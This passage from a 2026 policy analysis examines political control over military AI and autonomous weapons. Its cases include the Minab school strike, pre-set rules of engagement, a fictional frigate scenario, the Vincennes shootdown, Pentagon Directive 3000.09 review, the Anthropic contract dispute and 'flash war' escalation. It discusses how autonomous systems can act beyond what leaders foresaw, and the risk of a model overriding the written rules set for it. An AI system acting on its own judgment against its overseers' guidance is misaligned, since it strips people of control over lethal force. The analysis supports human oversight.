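The evidence so far suggests that AI did not make the original mistake. The compound was a prepared target, and people had failed to update its file for years. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new images might have caught the change. RUSI also calls the mistake a human error, but considers it almost certain that AI tools played some part in planning the strike. Klare says the school was on an AI-generated target list, but also says that AI's role is unclear and cites officials who blamed human error. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation by late March that AI had been involved.

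Automation bias doesn't fit the reported facts well either. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, but commanders went ahead anyway. If so, they disregarded the software's alerts and trusted an old human judgment, which is nearly the opposite of deferring too much to a computer.

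Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but argue that fast systems turn stale data into strikes before anyone can verify it. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that files were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years but often were not, and that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day will strike more of the targets on such a list, including those nobody has checked recently. If CSIS is right that the old limit was about a tenth as many, planners without Maven would have had to choose which 100 targets to strike first. The Minab compound might not have been among them, but nobody outside the military can know.

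#### Whether speed was to blame

Haste seems to have mattered. Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. But the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. The school was not going to move, so they could have spent another week checking this target with little disadvantage. The rush came from a decision about when to attack and how much to hit at once, which civilian leaders had the power to change.

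Asking the president to approve each target would probably not have saved the school. The target sheet would have described a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, giving the president no reason to object, just as the staff who reviewed the Belgrade target saw no sign of an embassy. A rule against strikes based on files more than a few years old, unless someone had rechecked them, would have been more likely to save it. That rule would have worked only if leaders refused to let commanders waive it and the military had enough analysts to do the checking. In a July letter, more than two dozen senators asked whether the Pentagon had enough targeting staff for large-scale operations (U.S. Senate, 2026).

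#### Control after the strike

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost at once that the school had been hit. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third and most thorough stage had not begun by early July. Zachary Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. Another US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and took time to untangle.

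An investigator outside Central Command had submitted a report in April. By July the senators were demanding to see it, and Kaine wanted to know who still had to sign off on it. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The speed of targeting software can't explain this delay, which kept Congress and voters from judging how commanders had used their authority.

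## Political guidance set before the fighting starts

Leaders who can't approve each strike can still decide beforehand what their forces may do without asking, as Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons and later presidents have done with cyber operations. Setting guidance in advance addresses the objection that operations move too fast for political deliberation, because leaders can deliberate before the fighting starts. Its weakness is that they have to anticipate what the fighting will be like.

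### What leaders can fix in advance

War aims are the broadest form of guidance. Commanders learn from them what the fighting is for, and therefore which risks are worth taking. War aims constrain little if leaders keep changing them, as American leaders did in the first week of the Iran war, according to the Associated Press article *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026).

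Rules of engagement turn political aims into orders. The standing US rules let a commander fire in self-defence after a hostile act or a show of "hostile intent", defined as the threat of imminent force. For a particular operation, leaders can add permissions, forbid actions that the law of war allows, or rule out whole classes of target, such as dams or power stations. During the Korean War, Harry Truman kept American bombers from attacking Chinese airfields, although Chinese fighters flew from them, because he feared a wider war.

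Approval thresholds send only the most sensitive strikes up to a senior official. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air war, later said that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. A threshold that never leads to a refusal is weak evidence of political control, but this one may still have had an effect, since planners could choose a smaller bomb or a different hour to stay below it.

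In coalitions, governments add national restrictions. Several NATO members confined their troops to certain parts of Afghanistan, and an ally's representative at a joint air headquarters can usually refuse a target on their government's behalf. Governments can put an expiry date on any of these instruments so that leaders have to review it.

### Writing guidance for a machine

Software can't interpret a vague order as an officer can, so it needs conditions it can test. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that limits work better when designers build them into a system's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds than when outsiders review the system periodically. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) proposes one such design, in which commanders would load a drone before launch with the classes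 of target it can attack, a map that sets the maximum autonomy for each area, and a time limit. A drone that crossed a boundary or exceeded its time limit would switch to its most restrictive mode without needing a radio link.

| Instrument | Possible constraint on the system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic limit | Fire only if the target's position, allowing for navigation error, is inside a stored boundary | Navigation drifts under jamming |
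| Forbidden target class | Hold fire if the chance that the object is, say, a hospital exceeds 1% | Old data and disguised targets |
| Civilian-harm threshold | Request approval if estimated deaths exceed a set number | Estimating who is inside a building |
| National restriction | Reject an allied commander's task if it is not on the owner's list | Shared data may help an ally do the same thing |
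| Expiry date | Return to the most restrictive mode at a set time | The time may run out in mid-fight |
| War aim | No direct equivalent | Leaders must first translate it into the other limits |

Even setting a numerical threshold involves political choices. Suppose one strike will certainly kill five civilians, and another has a 1% chance of killing 500 and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of five, so a system that requests approval above ten expected deaths would carry out either one without approval. A leader who worries about catastrophes would need a different rule, such as requiring approval whenever the chance of killing more than ten people exceeds 0.5%. A limit on each strike doesn't limit the total. A thousand strikes, each with an expected toll of five, could go ahead without a minister's approval even though they add up to 5,000 expected deaths. At the pace of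 the Iran campaign, leaders would need a limit on the running total as well.

"Hostile intent" is harder to translate because it is about what someone else means to do. A system can measure speed, course, radar signals and whether a pilot answers a warning. But an airliner can fly straight towards a ship, and its pilot may be listening to another frequency. The Lieber Institute describes a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, to have commanders assign weights to the legal considerations and record them. The same method could combine signs of hostile intent into a score. That would make clear who chose the weights, but a high score would still be a guess about intent.

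### An invented case near a disputed coast

Suppose a government sends a frigate with automated defences to protect merchant ships near a coast that a neighbour also claims. The cabinet approves guidance for 14 days, with three tiers:

- Act freely: the system can shoot down any missile heading for the ships.
- Act and report: it can disable an uncrewed boat that ignores two warnings and comes within 3 km, and must report this to fleet headquarters at once.
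- Ask first: a minister must approve any attack on a crewed vessel or aircraft, any strike on land, and anything the other tiers don't cover.

On the fourth day, a launcher on the coast fires a missile, which the frigate detects 24 km away. At 300 metres per second it will hit in 80 seconds, and the system shoots it down. An uncrewed boat then approaches at 20 metres per second and ignores both warnings. When it crosses the 3 km line, 150 seconds from the frigate, the system disables it and sends a report. The captain asks to destroy the launcher. The minister refuses because a strike on land could turn a clash into a war, and accepts that the launcher may drive away and fire again. The drafters had foreseen this kind of attack, so the system could respond to the missile and the boat without waiting for approval, while the minister kept the decision that could widen the conflict.

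On the eighth day, the two governments agree to open talks. On the ninth, a storm disables a fishing boat with eight people aboard, one of them badly hurt. An uncrewed boat from the neighbour's coastguard tows it towards the frigate, which has the nearest doctor. The operator ashore has lost the radio link, so nobody answers the warnings. The uncrewed boat crosses the 3 km line and the system fires on it, leaving the fishermen adrift in the storm or killing them.

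The drafters had treated "no crew" as meaning "no lives at risk". The instruction to ask about anything not covered didn't help, because the guidance did cover an uncrewed boat that ignored warnings.

### Guidance as an incomplete contract

The main objection to pre-set guidance is that it cannot cover every event, and it gives the captain or the software on the spot the power to decide the rest. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made the underlying argument about contracts in 1986. When a contract is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some future events unaddressed, much of the real power belongs to whoever has the right to decide what it leaves open. Guidance covers routine cases, which need little political judgment, and fails in the unforeseen cases where leaders' judgment matters most.

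Fighting can quickly create situations that earlier guidance doesn't cover. US policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The policy's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't settle whether the swarm can pursue the tanks individually, or whether the officer who approved the original target is responsible if it hits the wrong vehicle.

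People fill many such gaps with common sense. Most sailors who saw the tow rope would have held fire. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that human contracts work partly because people share unwritten norms, which a machine following its specified objective doesn't automatically share. A newer AI model might notice the rope and understand what it meant. But if the model could then set aside the written rule, the cabinet would be relying on the model's judgment instead of the cabinet's own guidance.

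Defenders reply that guidance should default to restraint. This works when a system can tell that no rule fits. To handle the towing case, the system would also have to hold fire when a rule fits but the scene looks odd. An enemy could exploit that by putting a dummy in an explosive boat, and restraint would then endanger the crew under attack.

Another answer is to revise the guidance often. The cabinet could have tightened it on the day it agreed to talks, when a mistake became more politically damaging. But a new order has to reach the system, and jamming can block it. The Lieber Institute points out that jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy. An expiry time loaded before launch solves part of this problem, but if it is too short, ministers may renew the guidance every morning without reading it.

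Leaders can also rehearse their decisions in war games. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly took part in the 1983 game Proud Prophet, which ended in a huge simulated nuclear exchange. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who helped with the game, wrote that officials afterwards dropped several ideas about limited nuclear war. A rehearsal can't cover every event, but a minister who works through 20 unusual cases will at least learn what the guidance permits.

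None of these replies makes guidance complete. The safest approach is to limit how much harm the system can do before a person looks. If the frigate had only been able to jam an approaching boat or foul its propeller until someone on the bridge had checked the camera, the mistake on the ninth day would probably have been recoverable. The 150 seconds available were enough for that check.

### The USS Vincennes

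On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

The rules of engagement reflected an earlier attack, in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The captain had authority to defend the ship but never fired, and the Navy relieved him of command. Washington then stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers therefore had permission to fire on an aircraft that showed hostile intent, and the investigation concluded that he had acted within the rules.

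Consulting a superior first didn't prevent the mistake. Rogers told his superior that he planned to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed, provided that Rogers warned it first. Rogers warned it repeatedly and held fire until it was much closer, but most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The superior was relying on the *Vincennes* for information, so his approval was not an independent check.

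The *Vincennes* had the Aegis combat system, which, as the Lieber Institute explains, lets a commander select preset modes of response instead of approving every interception. But the crew fired these missiles by hand. The system's records showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software with a rule against firing on a climbing aircraft in a civilian air corridor might have held fire, but software that treated an approaching aircraft as hostile once it ignored warnings would have fired, probably sooner than the crew did. The Department of Defense's current policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, which addresses part of what went wrong.

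David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The two captains had the same guidance but reached opposite conclusions, so the words "hostile intent" left much to each captain's judgment. The *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters during the gunboat fight, and airliners crossed the area every day. Orders to stay out of those waters and equipment for talking directly to civilian air traffic control might have helped more, because neither would have required anyone to guess a pilot's intentions.

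### Iranian units in 2026

In a more extreme case, Iranian forces appear to have kept fighting on instructions from leaders who had since been killed. The day after the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei and senior commanders, Al Jazeera asked Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi about attacks on neighbouring countries. He replied that Iranian units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions "given to them in advance". Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) also quotes him as saying that an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, "was not our choice".

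RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* describes how Iran had organised the Revolutionary Guards into 31 provincial commands, each with its own headquarters and able to fight if it lost contact with Tehran. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026), the Guards adopted this model after watching American strikes quickly disable centralised regimes. The model kept Iran firing, but experts told RFE/RL that it also made miscalculation more likely.

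On 7 March, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries. He suggested that Iran's units had been under "fire at will" instructions (The Star, 2026). The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* quotes him as saying that forces without commanders "acted on their own authority".

Iranian officials had an obvious reason to blame isolated units. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* counts 137 missiles and 209 drones fired at the United Arab Emirates on the first day, with Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait also under attack within hours, and argues that this looks like a planned regional operation. That is good evidence that units were not improvising, but it fits well with their carrying out a plan they already had. Iran had threatened before the war to widen any conflict, so those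 who set the guidance may have intended much of the damage to its neighbours.

If Araghchi was telling the truth, the Oman case is the better evidence for the incomplete-contract objection. But drafters could easily have foreseen that Iran might need Oman, its mediator, and a list of countries not to attack is one of the simplest limits to write. The failure may therefore have come from careless drafting.

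Revising the guidance proved difficult too. On 6 March the interim leadership council decided to halt attacks on neighbours unless attacks came from their territory. Missiles and drones were still flying towards Gulf states the next day, and the armed forces' spokesman gave a different account of the policy. The Associated Press took this as a sign that politicians were not in full command. But the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, so Pezeshkian had little control over them even before the war. Leaders can also use guidance to remove limits in advance. In autumn 2026 the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, told army commanders to answer any threat at once and "without geographical restrictions", according to APA's *Iran's Supreme Leader instructs army to respond to new threats*.

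### The revised US targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained it and described it in June. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the main change is that the doctrine describes future systems in which AI could initiate some steps while a human supervises. Under current procedures, a human initiates each action. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

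Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, writes as though commanders had already moved from initiating strikes to monitoring them. Amoussou's summary describes a possible future system, so it doesn't support that reading. "Initiating" could also mean just pointing a satellite at a suspicious truck. The Institute for National Strategic Studies recommends a boundary that would make the difference clear. Software that gathers and classifies intelligence would have more latitude, while designating or attacking a target would require immediate human approval.

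If the Pentagon does let AI initiate actions, guidance set in advance will have to cover more decisions. A person who starts an action has at least noticed that there is a choice to make, but a supervisor may see an action started by software only after it is under way. Choosing which actions software can start therefore becomes a political decision. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) confirms that the service's own targeting manual, released on 1 May, incorporates updates from the joint doctrine and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention AI. As of September the joint text was still unpublished, so voters could not check which actions it allowed AI to initiate.

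## Senior approval of autonomous weapons

Officials can also limit autonomous weapons by deciding which ones the military may build and field. The American rules for that decision are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. Officials give these approvals before the fighting, so the pace of operations doesn't reduce the time they have to deliberate.

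### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains in a March 2026 primer that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and that human judgment does not mean manual control. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, with a person selecting each target, although many people believe it does. A commander who understands how such a weapon behaves, and decides when, where and why to launch it, could satisfy the rule even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

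A 2018 government paper that the primer quotes calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and allows the right level of judgment to differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Some flexibility is reasonable in a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts tanks. But it makes a breach of the rule hard to prove, because an official can nearly always argue that the level chosen was appropriate.

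The directive's narrower requirements are easier to test. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

British policy sounds stricter than the American directive, but both might allow a weapon that nobody watches in flight. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it accepted that this involvement could consist of setting the system's limits beforehand. A clearer difference is that the American directive, unlike the British policy statement, names the officials who have to approve a weapon.

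### Two rounds of approval

Autonomous weapons must pass a two-stage senior review unless they are exempt. Three officials must all agree at each stage.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment, accounts for risks to non-targets and limits failures; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
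| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests were realistic; operators have adequate training; staff can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves; the legal review is complete |

The under secretaries are civilians whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so civilians hold two of the three votes each time. Neither the president nor the defense secretary has to see the request.

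An approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. A modified version must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Commanders must also use the weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing and approval.

### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

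The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at "materiel" (equipment).
- Autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions.
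- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive as a whole also does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones or software that isn't part of a weapon. A targeting system such as Maven can therefore propose thousands of targets without needing senior review, as long as people select the targets.

The exemption for defending crews is easy to justify because a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, and navies have used automatic guns for this purpose for decades. In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which is harder to justify because it lets a weapon open fire on its own to protect a vehicle with no one aboard. Both exemptions cover only materiel (equipment) targets, but an aircraft with a crew aboard would apparently still count as materiel, so this limit protects people less than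 it seems to.

These defensive systems are also the ones most likely to fire first in a crisis, the situation that worries Ashley Deeks. But the danger is limited because the exemption covers intercepting an attack, not retaliating for one. A system that automatically struck back at the launcher would need senior review.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it. A weapon ordered to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group". The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. But the directive doesn't require the three officials to confirm that decision, so a program office that interprets "specific target group" broadly could avoid submitting a weapon for their review.

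Any of the four officials who take part in senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that term or set a time limit on the waiver. War is the most obvious reason to request one, so the waiver could remove the review just when commanders most want new weapons quickly.

### What the public knows about its use

In 2019, seven years after the requirement for senior review began, Pentagon officials said no weapon had yet needed it. In November 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any autonomous weapon was under assessment. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its 2026 primer that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed any lethal autonomous weapons.

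The 2019 statement has several possible explanations. The military may not have wanted weapons of this kind. The prospect of a review may have discouraged it from proposing them, which would mean the review requirement restrained the military even though no review took place. Program offices may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, in which case the requirement restrained the military very little.

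Congress has since required more information. The defense act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. These reports and notices let some lawmakers check whether the review works, but they don't give Congress a vote on any weapon.

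### Control over a weapon and control over a crisis

In senior review, officials approve a type of weapon, usually years before anyone knows where the United States will use it. Suppose they approve a drone that searches an area for air defence radars and attacks the ones it finds. It passes its tests and never leaves its assigned area. Three years later, during a border crisis, a commander assigns it an area that includes a strip of a nuclear-armed neighbour's territory. The drone works as the reviewers expected, but it may start a war by destroying a radar there.

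This would not count as a failure under the directive. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and the commander in this example meant to destroy radars. The reviewers' checklist does not cover how an adversary would interpret an attack or whether the attack could widen a conflict. The under secretary for policy could raise these questions anyway, but the Pentagon could easily add them to the list.

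Reviewers can still affect escalation through a weapon's design. A president can't call off an attack if the weapon has no way of receiving the order. If reviewers insist on a recall signal, a time limit or reliable navigation, later leaders have more ways to limit escalation. Whether those leaders use them depends on the rules of engagement and other guidance for the operation.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

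In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language can't forbid a use the law allows. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the department could relax it, and the newly permitted uses would be lawful unless some other law prohibited them.

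Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, but that a contractor should not decide how the military could use its tools.

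On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a business out of defense work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation.

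OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. The terms it published bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This excludes less than it appears to, because the directive requires human judgment but generally not human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later change to the directive would not loosen this limit.

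The Pentagon's argument about civilian control has some merit. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that can withdraw a tool during a war has power over military operations without answering to voters. But a company that declines to sell a product for a certain purpose isn't commanding anyone, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The dispute mattered so much partly because Congress had passed no law on when a machine may select human targets, which left the Pentagon's own policy and its suppliers' terms as the main limits.

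### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive. The memorandum also addressed the Anthropic dispute without naming the company. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

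The memorandum doesn't make clear whether the new directive should be looser or stricter. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced the update. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, thought 90 days was a tight deadline.

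The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. The department may have issued a new version without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If so, the 2024 defense act entitles the defense committees to a description of the changes and the reasons for them.

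A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. It also gives the department a regular chance to weaken the rules, and a president who wants fewer limits could get them without a vote in Congress.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other robotic weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its "service-like authorities" would let it do some of the buying and training that the army, navy and air force normally do for themselves. Hegseth wanted to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

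The planning team wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and for the name of a proposed commander to reach Trump by 7 January. The memo says that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let the Pentagon begin the reorganisation before lawmakers agreed to it.

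None of the announced plans exempts the command's weapons from senior review. But the 2023 directive lists the organisations that must submit weapons for approval, including the military departments and US Special Operations Command, and the new command isn't on the list. If it starts developing weapons itself, an updated directive should name it. Otherwise, the command and the listed organisations could each assume that the other was responsible for submitting them.

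### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill on 10 June, five days after Trump's memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the review process into law and add more specific requirements. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

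| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A condition of the exemptions for defensive weapons, but not a general rule | Weapons must allow supervision by human operators |
| Termination | Operators need clear ways to deactivate functions | Weapons need methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safes that enable manual control |
| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data sources | The military must keep records of target selection data and logic, and track failures and near misses |
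| Senior review | Pentagon policy, which the department can change | Part of federal law |
| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

The requirements on supervision and termination could be the biggest change. Read strictly, they might rule out a drone that keeps hunting for targets after jamming has cut its radio link, which the directive allows. A looser reading would require only that operators can supervise the drone when the link works. The committee's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons makes the looser reading more likely, but a law that left the question open would invite the kind of argument that presidents have had with Congress over what counts as "hostilities".

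Better records would help most after an attack. Investigators could find out why a weapon selected a target, and Congress could see whether the same error kept happening.

The ban on AI launch decisions would put an existing principle into binding law. In the 2025 defense act, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Joe Biden's administration set a more direct rule in its guidance on AI in national security, but Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's AI memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including that rule.

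Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the Senate draft does not include that ban. A president could therefore make the final decision personally while choosing among targets that software had selected. That would comply with the draft but would not address Erskine and Miller's worry about advice that leaders can't audit.

#### Why the bill stalled

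The dispute over the Iran war has held up these rules. On 14 July, the Senate vote to begin work on the defense bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Democrats did not want to treat it as routine while Trump continued the war without authorization. The House passed its version eight days later by 216 to 212, according to Lee's (2026) *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans also planned to attach a voter identification bill that lacked enough support in the Senate.

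Legis1 reported that the Senate had taken no further step by 1 September. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits in the bill. The bill does not seem to have become law by early December. Both chambers must agree on one text before any of the Senate's requirements can take effect. If they don't agree before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

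### Is the review too slow or too weak?

The best argument that senior review is too slow is the pace of change in drone warfare. In Ukraine, both sides have altered their drones and jammers within weeks. Under the directive, a substantial change in a weapon's algorithms or in the enemy's expected countermeasures can require two new approvals. If a drone needed a substantial change every month and each review took three months, the approved version would always be out of date. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

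But the reviewers can approve a weapon broadly enough to cover expected changes, and the directive already requires that staff can reprogram it quickly. No public example shows the review delaying a weapon that forces needed, and if no weapon had needed the review by 2019, it can't have delayed many before then. Other procedures may cause more delay. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth tried in November to speed up the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A supervised weapon that protects a base from drones is already exempt from senior review, so a faster review would do little for it.

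The text also supports the view that the review is too weak. Every official involved works for the department that wants the weapon, one of them can waive the whole process, and the Pentagon can rewrite the criteria. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent operational testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

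A stricter US rule requiring an operator to approve every target might make a weapon useless whenever an enemy jammed its link to the operator, and crews might die as a result. Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue, as the US government has since 2018, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians. That may be true of some weapons, which is a reason to test them properly, but even a perfectly accurate strike could widen a war.

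The Pentagon could make this disagreement much easier to settle by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it rejected, how long the reviews took and how often the deputy secretary granted a waiver. Publishing these numbers would reveal very little about any particular weapon.

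## Unintended escalation and the ability to end a war

Senior reviewers examine one weapon at a time, but in a crisis that weapon might face an enemy weapon. Even if both worked exactly as their designers intended, they could start a serious fight before any leader had decided on one, and leaders who then wanted to stop it might be unable to.

### How a flash war could start

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first version of Directive 3000.09, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worries about a "flash war". In such a war, machines would respond to each other so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how one might begin:

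1. During a political crisis, two states station swarms of armed drones close to each other.
2. Each side programs its swarm to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because the enemy may destroy a swarm that waits.
3. One side's software misreads something harmless, such as sun glint that looks like a rocket flame.
4. Its swarm fires.
5. The other swarm detects a real attack and fires back, which gives the first side's software real evidence of hostility.
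6. The exchange continues, and commanders learn of it only after they have taken losses.

The misread glint is the only error. After that, both systems respond correctly to what their sensors detect. Neither side can test beforehand how the two systems will interact, because it doesn't have the enemy's software.

Altmann and Sauer also give a harmless example. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices, worked out that one program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other about 1.2706 times. Each rule made sense alone. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the other probably had no copy and needed a margin to buy one. Together, they multiplied the price in every round by:

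0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

Ten rounds of repricing raised the book's price nearly elevenfold. But the programs took weeks to reach the peak price, so one seller noticed and intervened before anybody bought the book.

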